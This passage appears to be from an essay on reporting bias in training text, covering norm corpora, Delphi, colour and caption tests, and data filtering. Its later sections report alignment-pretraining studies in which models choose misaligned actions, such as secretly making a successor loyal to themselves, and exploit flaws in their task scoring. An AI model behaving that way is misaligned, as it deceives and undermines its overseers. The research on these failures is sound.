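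The three labels combine how common a behavior is with whether it is right. "Expected" means either required by duty or very likely, and "unexpected" means either forbidden or very unlikely. Juggling in a bank and robbing it would both be labeled unexpected, so a model trained on the labels alone could learn that both are unusual without learning that only the robbery is wrong.

Other people then rated a sample of the entries and some that GPT-3 had written in the same format.

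| Rating | Workers' entries | GPT-3's entries |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions can all be true at once | 82.5% | 95.0% |
| The conditions are relevant | 81.7% | 87.8% |
| The conditions help to express a norm | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| The label is correct | 55.0% | 61.1% |

Only about half of the workers' entries had a label that most raters considered correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in background. For example, one worker knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year, and another did not. But background cannot easily explain why raters thought the conditions in more than a sixth of the entries could not all be true at once.

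Ziems and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's entries may have scored higher because they were more conventional. Raters can easily confirm that customers drink coffee in cafés, but the unusual cases NormBank was meant to collect are harder to judge. Whatever the reason, a model trained on NormBank learns many judgments that other people would reject.

### What Delphi learned

Delphi, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best-known test of training a model on norm corpora. Users could type a short description of almost any act and receive a verdict such as "It's rude". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank (separate from NormBank), which contains 1.7 million judgments from Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS, Moral Stories and a collection of social media posts labelled for prejudice.

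Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that about 1.5 million of the examples in Delphi's dataset came from Social Chemistry 101. They turned its rules into many statements and questions, partly by reversing judgments and adding context. Delphi's training therefore depended heavily on a corpus whose prompts came mostly from confessions, disputes and requests for advice.

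Delphi's verdicts matched the crowd workers' judgments for 92.8% of new examples from the Commonsense Norm Bank, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 and 60.2% for GPT-3. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models need explicit moral teaching. But GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included some examples, so a large part of its deficit came from a prompt that didn't show what sort of answer was expected. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the data, about 1,700 judgments. It must already have learned most of what it needed from pretraining and subsequent training on common-sense questions.

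The test examples also came from the same corpus as the training examples, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the model handles acts that the corpus leaves out. The researchers therefore wrote 259 new situations with varying amounts of detail. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It did clearly better than GPT-3 on the new situations.

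### Why heavy breathing seemed wrong

Ziems and colleagues found that Delphi also judged some often harmless acts to be inappropriate, including breathing heavily, yelling and clenching your fists, and asking people about their sex lives. NormBank has contexts in which each of these is acceptable, such as an athlete breathing heavily on a running track, a passenger yelling with clenched fists on a roller coaster, and a doctor asking about a patient's sex life at a routine check-up.

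Reporting bias could cause such errors even if every judgment in the training data were correct. When a description leaves out the context, a model has to average over the contexts it has learned:

share of bad verdicts = the sum, over all contexts, of (the context's share of cases × the share of people who judge the act bad there)

Suppose that 98 of 100 cases of heavy breathing come from exercise and two from anonymous phone calls, and that everyone judges the exercise fine and the calls bad. People would then judge 2% of real cases bad. But if they write about the calls as often as the exercise, half of the judgments in the training data will be "bad". A model given only the words "breathing heavily" may then label the action bad.

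This explanation fits the error, but nobody has traced Delphi's verdict to particular training examples. Delphi may instead have learned unpleasant associations with the phrase during pretraining. Ziems and colleagues say that systems like Delphi tend to assume the most typical context. For heavy breathing, that context should be exercise, unless the model has learned which contexts are typical in complaints.

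Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested whether Delphi recognised human rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people into 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property." Delphi rejected 1.3% of them. Most of the worst errors concerned poor or homeless people and people from regions in conflict, which looks like ordinary prejudice. But Delphi also sometimes denied rights to wealthy, beautiful or non-disabled people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention such advantages except to criticise privilege. If so, Delphi learned about non-disabled people mainly from the unusual texts that describe them as non-disabled.

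The error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people "should have" each right. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from Delphi treating a statement about rights as a claim about how people are actually treated.

Visitors to Delphi's public website exposed another gap by asking about acts such as "mass genocide for greater good". Few people would ask a forum about that, and the Commonsense Norm Bank had too few examples of such trade-offs. The researchers collected about 200,000 further judgments on questions from the website and trained a new version, which rejected 0.7% of the original statements about rights. For another version, they added explicit principles by hand, such as "do not kill", which people find too obvious to mention. This version did better on morally charged trick questions and slightly worse on the Commonsense Norm Bank.

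### The dispute over Delphi

Delphi went online in October 2021, and odd verdicts soon spread on social media. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi labeled spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15 million "okay" and $15 billion "wasteful". Other verdicts were racist or sexist. The website added a disclaimer within days, and then terms that users had to accept.

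Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that the problems were more fundamental than a few bad answers. One objection was that a model needs a representative sample of situations to learn moral judgment from examples, and they doubted that anyone could say what such a sample would look like. All the source datasets relied at least partly on Reddit, and the annotators were mostly white and North American.

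A corpus can be representative of different things. A representative sample of human actions would consist mostly of acts that nobody bothers to judge. A sample of moral disputes might look rather like r/AmITheAsshole, and a sample of users' questions would include trick questions about genocide. A corpus that represents one of these well can be badly skewed as a sample of the others.

Talat and colleagues also found that some of Delphi's judgments were not about morality. Its output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", though doing so is unwise but wrongs nobody. They objected to the claim that Delphi only describes people's morals, because labeling an act wrong for users prescribes behavior, whatever the system's makers intend. They also argued that an average of opinions cannot replace moral debate, in which a minority may turn out to be right. The slaveholders' advertisements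 illustrate the danger, since a model trained on the majority judgments of slaveholders would have labeled slavery acceptable.

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues answer such criticisms in general terms. They say Delphi is meant to predict the judgments of American participants, which they do not necessarily endorse. They defend the mixture of moral rules and social conventions by citing psychologists who see no clear line between the two, though this defense does not cover advice about allergies. They also accept that Delphi has absorbed prejudices and has learned little about other cultures. For example, it labeled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

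Their main defence draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for common patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later argued that general principles should also correct those judgments, which is what the version of Delphi with explicit principles tries to do. This partly answers the objection about averaging, although somebody still has to choose the principles. It does not solve the sampling problem, because a principle can correct a bad verdict only if it covers the case, and "Do not kill" does not cover heavy breathing.

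Jiang and colleagues also say that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday decisions. That limit is reasonable, but Delphi's public website gave verdicts on request, which made the limit easy to ignore. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists the blurring of description and prescription among the main criticisms of the project.

### Judgments without frequencies

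Norm corpora record what people think of an act, and sometimes how many people would agree, but not how often people do it. The balance of good and bad conduct in each corpus comes from how it was made.

| Corpus | What sets the balance of good and bad |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | The situations people posted and the rules workers thought of |
| Scruples | Who asked the forum for a verdict |
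| ETHICS (short scenarios) | One clearly wrong scenario for each that is not |
| Moral Stories | One moral and one immoral action per story |
| Goofus and Gallant | One badly behaved boy and one well-behaved boy |
| NormBank | Workers' contexts for each of three labels |

Suppose that 980 of 1,000 canteen customers pay for lunch and 20 leave without paying. A paired corpus would have one sentence about paying and one about leaving without paying, each labeled with the correct judgment. It would be useful for learning that leaving without paying is wrong, but anyone who used it to estimate how many customers do so would get 50% instead of 2%.

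Some of these choices are easy to improve. The survey by Strimling and colleagues combined every behaviour on a list with every situation, so it did not depend on anyone having complained. Corpus builders could also ask people separate questions about what is right and what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* asks language models both questions about the same scenario, and also asks what the model itself would do. People's answers about behaviour would still be guesses, and people tend to overestimate how dishonest others are, so the answers would need checking against records of what people actually did.

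## Whether more text or different text removes the bias

Norm corpora are tiny compared with pretraining data, so a thorough correction of reporting bias would probably have to happen in pretraining. Some researchers hope that larger models will infer unstated common sense from indirect evidence, and the theorem on recovering entailment from text suggests that this is partly possible in principle. Sceptics reply that writers leave out the same things however much they write, so a larger corpus only repeats the omissions.

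Tests with the colours of everyday objects suggest that more text removes the bias, while tests with image captions suggest that it doesn't, though less clearly than they seem to. Developers can also change the text itself, and in experiments so far, adding good examples has usually worked better than removing bad ones. But these experiments measured models' behaviour, not their predictions of how honest people are.

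### Colours in smaller models

Colour is a convenient test because writers rarely mention an object's usual colour, and anyone who has seen the object can name it. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked online workers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then counted how often a colour word comes just before the object's name in the books. It did so in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. Reporting bias predicts this difference, since writers have less reason to state a colour that readers would already assume.

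The researchers also had 14 text-only models, including versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, fill in the colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are ___." The models' answers correlated at about 0.63 with the counts from books, but only at 0.40 to 0.43 with people's ratings. On average, the models matched people's ratings of single-colour objects slightly less well than the raw counts did, so Paik and colleagues conclude that models amplify the bias. That conclusion depends on which models one averages. The best version of RoBERTa matched people a little better than the counts did (0.48 against 0.42). Shwartz and Choi's claim that models amplify the bias has a similar weakness.

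Training on pictures as well as text helped. A photograph of a banana shows its colour even if the caption doesn't mention it. Paik and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict colours from the numbers inside each model, using 311 of the objects. On objects the classifiers had not seen, the average correlation between their predictions and people's ratings was 0.64 for CLIP, a model trained on captioned photographs, and 0.55 for the best text-only model.

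Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, extended the test to shape, material, size and which things appear together. Models trained with images again did better but still showed reporting bias, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Text can also mislead, as in their example of penguins, whose most common colour in Wikipedia is blue because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

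### Colours in larger models

All of these models were small by later standards. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the colour test with much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, whose largest version has 540 billion weights. The models completed sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For GPT-3 and PaLM, the prompt began with five completed examples. The table shows how often each source gave the colour that people rated most common.

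| Source of the answer | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
|---|---|---|
| Counts from books | 36.3% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (335 million weights) | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 58.2% | 73.2% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion) | 63.1% | 82.3% |

The comparison even favours RoBERTa, whose score uses the best of ten wordings for each object. The 80.8% score also understates how well the largest PaLM did. Of ten errors on single-colour objects that Liu and colleagues examined, only one was clearly wrong (red picnic baskets), and the others were debatable, such as grey kangaroos. As PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion weights, its correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while its correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

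Without the five examples, however, the largest PaLM chose the right colour only 42.6% of the time, and its answers followed the book counts (0.66) more closely than people's ratings (0.46). Examples such as "most carrots have the color orange" show the model that the question is about ordinary colours. So a large model may have learned what is ordinary and still follow writers' habits unless the prompt steers it away. A single word in the prompt can help. Without examples, GPT-3 was right 55.5% of the time when the sentence was about "most" bananas, but only 27.3% when it was about "some".

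The results show that scale helped a lot, but not how the larger models learned the colours. The models may have inferred them from hints, such as advice to wait until green bananas ripen, or remembered plain statements from picture books and encyclopedias that smaller models failed to retain. The second explanation remains possible because Liu and colleagues compared the models with counts of neighbouring words in books, not with the models' own training text. They also acknowledge that longer passages might state the usual colour.

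### What captions leave out

Kamath and colleagues provide the main evidence that scale alone does not remove the bias. They studied models that handle both images and text, and the captions those models learn from. Someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people. They searched four collections of captions for words that express position, number, negation and time, then checked samples of 100 by hand to estimate how many captions used those words to describe the picture.

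| Collection | Position | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (captions from the web) | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by paid workers) | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training text of LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training text of Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. Having GPT-4 write much of LLaVA's text did not remove the omissions, and it added mistakes, such as "left of" for something on the right.

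On tests of these four skills, ten models with public training text averaged 54 points below people, who scored 100%. Six of the ten were versions of CLIP, which only matches pictures with captions. The best of the ten, a version of Molmo, was about 27 points below people. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model with undisclosed training text, was about 13 points below. Both did worst on negation, where Molmo scored 41.3% and o1 scored 64.7%.

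Kamath and colleagues tested the effect of scale directly by comparing 32 versions of CLIP that differed in size and amount of training data. Larger versions were no better at position or time and barely better at negation. They improved at counting, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores on three of the four tests, which suggests that the omissions are not limited to English.

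These results are weaker evidence about language models than the title *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* suggests. CLIP learns by picking the right caption for a picture, and it can usually do so from the main objects while ignoring "not" or "left of". A model that predicts text has to predict those words too. LLaVA-1.5, which generates text, improved from 37.6% to 61.7% on position when its size roughly doubled, although it got slightly worse at negation. The colour tests used far larger language models.

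### Asking for what people omit

Kamath and colleagues then tried to change what people write by having them caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With COCO's original instructions, which did not ask for any of the four kinds of information, 2% of the captions included a negation and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the researchers asked for all four, those shares rose to 52% and 44%. When they asked only for counts and positions, people included more counts and positions but hardly ever mentioned time.

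Asking for longer captions did not remove the bias. When 50 captions had to be at least 50 words long, people mentioned counts and positions about twice as often, but none of the captions used a negation or mentioned time. People who have to write more apparently write more of what they would have mentioned anyway.

In a small test of whether such text improves a model, the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 further training on about 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. A control version trained on as many examples, only 6.9% of which involved counting, scored 50.7%. The extra counting examples therefore added about four points, but the model was still about 46 points below people. The extra examples came from an existing dataset of questions about pictures, not from captions written under the new instructions.

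Kamath and colleagues remark in passing that text models once had the same problem and that large commonsense corpora overcame it. They cite corpora from 2019 but no test showing that these corpora solved the problem. Their point about instructions counts against the remark, since a corpus supplies only the kinds of information its builders request. Datasets of written norms are limited in the same way to what their builders request.

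### From colours and captions to morals

Injunctive norms, such as that borrowers should return things, resemble typical colours, such as the yellow of ripe bananas. Nearly everyone agrees on both, and many sentences make sense only if readers assume them. Larger models should therefore get better at both, which is consistent with how accurately recent models predict American manners.

How often people act morally is harder to learn from text than what colour things are. In the colour test, a model only had to name the most common of 11 colours, so it could be right about bananas whether it gave yellow a probability of 51% or 99%. But someone who asks how many people cheat on their expenses needs a number, and a model might learn from indirect evidence that most people are honest without learning whether "most" means 60% or 95%. The colour ratings also came from people who had seen plenty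 of bananas, whereas hardly anyone sees other people's expense fraud.

Captions are a special case because the reader can see the picture, so the writer can leave out how many cats there are. Someone telling a story about a neighbour has to supply whatever the listener needs. The finding about instructions probably carries over to stories, though. People asked for longer stories about office life would most likely write longer accounts of quarrels, so a researcher who wants accounts of uneventful cooperation has to ask for them.

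Photographs probably help less with conduct than with colour. A photograph of a banana shows its colour, but people choose which events to photograph, and few would photograph a colleague not taking someone else's lunch from the fridge. Records made whether or not an event is interesting, such as a shop's till receipts, would capture ordinary conduct more the way photographs capture a banana's colour.

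### Filtering out wrongdoing

Removing accounts of wrongdoing to correct their overrepresentation in text can also remove the evidence that the acts are wrong. In the invented example of the promises, there are 9.5 accounts of kept promises and 25 of broken ones. To bring broken promises down to their true share of 5%, a developer would have to delete 24.5 of the 25, along with 98% of the apologies, excuses and complaints from which a model could learn that people ought to keep promises.

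Developers filter pretraining text for purposes other than correcting reporting bias. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data, which would do little to change how often the text mentions kept promises relative to broken ones.

Some evidence suggests that removing too much harmful text backfires. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures. They then gave the models safety training, followed by training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Finally, they measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

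| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain the harm | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often than the model trained on all the text. Maini and colleagues suggest that the safest-text model never learned to recognise harmful material and so could not respond to it properly.

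Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested a similar idea by adding toxic text. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus posts from the abusive forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text fixed so that a reduction in it could not explain any harm. They trained on each mixture twice and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

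| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from the direction associated with toxicity. Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic without steering, but easier to correct with it. Li and colleagues found that the model also represented toxicity more distinctly, which would give steering a clearer target. Strong steering made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but weak steering had little effect on this. When more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan, the benefit under steering began to shrink.

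By analogy, a model may need accounts of theft to tell theft from borrowing. But toxicity describes how people talk, and a sober report of a burglary contains none. Neither experiment tested whether removing accounts of wrongdoing changes a model's estimate of how common wrongdoing is.

### Adding explanation and moral instruction

Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite much harmful text, keeping the subject matter but adding an explanation. In their example, the original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and it notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent tells a child that people did "very hurtful things" because of racism.

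Rewriting of this kind could correct text that takes a wrong for granted, as the slaveholders' newspaper advertisements did. But it can add criticism only where the rewriting model detects a wrong, so it might miss a practice that the model's own training text treats as normal. The added explanation can also displace facts. The original page gives the place and year, Duluth and 1920, but the published part of the conversation mentions neither.

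For the most harmful text, Maini and colleagues generated dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same lesson, which they call moral education. They say moral education brought the largest gain, but it lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 5.1 points, while the refusals lowered it by 8.5. Moral education was also added last, so the experiment does not show what it would achieve alone.

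These lessons all start from harmful material such as harassment and fraud. They add reasons not to defraud people, but no accounts of ordinary honest behavior, such as paying for lunch. Compliance with harmful requests is also a narrow measure, because a model could refuse to help with a burglary and still greatly overestimate how many people commit one.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

The clearest experiment on adding good examples used text about AI systems rather than people. Stories about AI probably have their own reporting bias, since novelists have little reason to write about a computer that simply does its job. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the AI described in their training text. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model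 a set of scenarios and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself.

The added stories made up about 1% of the training text. They matched the situations in one set of questions but not the other.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
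| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and the effect carried over to questions without matching stories. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed text with repeats of other documents, so the filtered model did not train on less text.

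Much of the difference lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice on 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with stories of misbehaving AI ended up better than the unfiltered one, similar to the 4chan result. The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points on average. However, each model was trained only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

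*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who trained models on documents about how often language models exploit flaws in the scoring of their tasks. Models exploited these flaws more when the documents described this behavior as more common, and less when the documents described it as less common. If this is right, exaggerating how common a wrong is among AI systems may affect how models behave as well as their estimates of how common it is.

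Neither result shows what models expect of people. The added stories also weren't about routine decency, since many showed an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it. The human equivalent would be a cashier who resists the temptation to steal from the till, not one who gives the right change all day without thinking about it.

### When later training contradicts the text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that what models learn from added text can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, they invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, and wrote a charter of rules for sharing the work fairly. They trained some models on text about clerks who follow the charter, and others on text about clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 assignments in which both approaches gave the same answer.

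When the two approaches later conflicted, the models that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the practice assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, and the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, these models still recalled and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Adherence was also weak for the two of the charter's seven rules that appeared in the added text but not in the practice assignments. The added text raised one model's adherence to these rules from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the text described the two rules without showing anyone apply them. This matters for moral instruction because a developer cannot write a worked example for every norm that people leave unstated.

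The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues mostly trained one model per condition. They also cite conflicting results. Researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of such documents can last through later reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that they tended to disappear when models learned to reason. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports another gap between stated belief and conduct. Documents convinced a model that exploiting flaws in its scoring was compatible with good behaviour, but it still behaved worse in other ways once it had learned to exploit them.

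### The cost of overcorrection

Adding accounts of good conduct can also overcorrect the bias. In the promises example, a developer who kept all 25 accounts of broken promises would need 475 accounts of kept ones, 50 times as many as writers produced, to reach the true rate of 5% broken. With 4,975 accounts of kept promises, broken ones would make up only 0.5%. The developer would already have to know the true rate to choose the right number.

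A model can overestimate how well people behave even without such additions, as GPT-4 did when it underestimated how many players in economic games would steal. This optimism can hurt the people who most need a warning. Suppose that 5% of the flats advertised on a website are frauds, and that fraudsters are 20 times as likely as honest landlords to demand a deposit before a viewing. If a tenant receives such a demand, the chance of fraud is 51%. A model that estimates the share of frauds at only 0.5% would put the chance at 9%, and might advise the tenant to pay. It would make this error even though it recognized that fraud is wrong and that the demand is suspicious, because its estimate of how many landlords are honest was too high.

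Adding explanations could cause the opposite problem by making minor wrongs seem too serious. If a developer attached a lesson to every account of a white lie, the text would suggest even more strongly that white lies make people angry. Models already tend to predict more punishment for everyday wrongs than people do. Maini and colleagues rewrote only text they had classified as harmful, so their method may not have this effect, but nobody seems to have checked.

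They checked whether their models refused too many harmless requests by testing them on 300 that only sounded harmful. The paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals, but the section on the test contradicts this, reporting no apparent loss.

To show a model how often people act morally, it might be safer to add text that states the rates, such as surveys, audits and the results of lost-wallet experiments. One accurate sentence can give the share of people who returned a wallet, without the need for thousands of stories in the right proportion. But a model may not use such figures when it needs them, just as GPT-4 overestimated giving in dictator games even though the real average had already been published.
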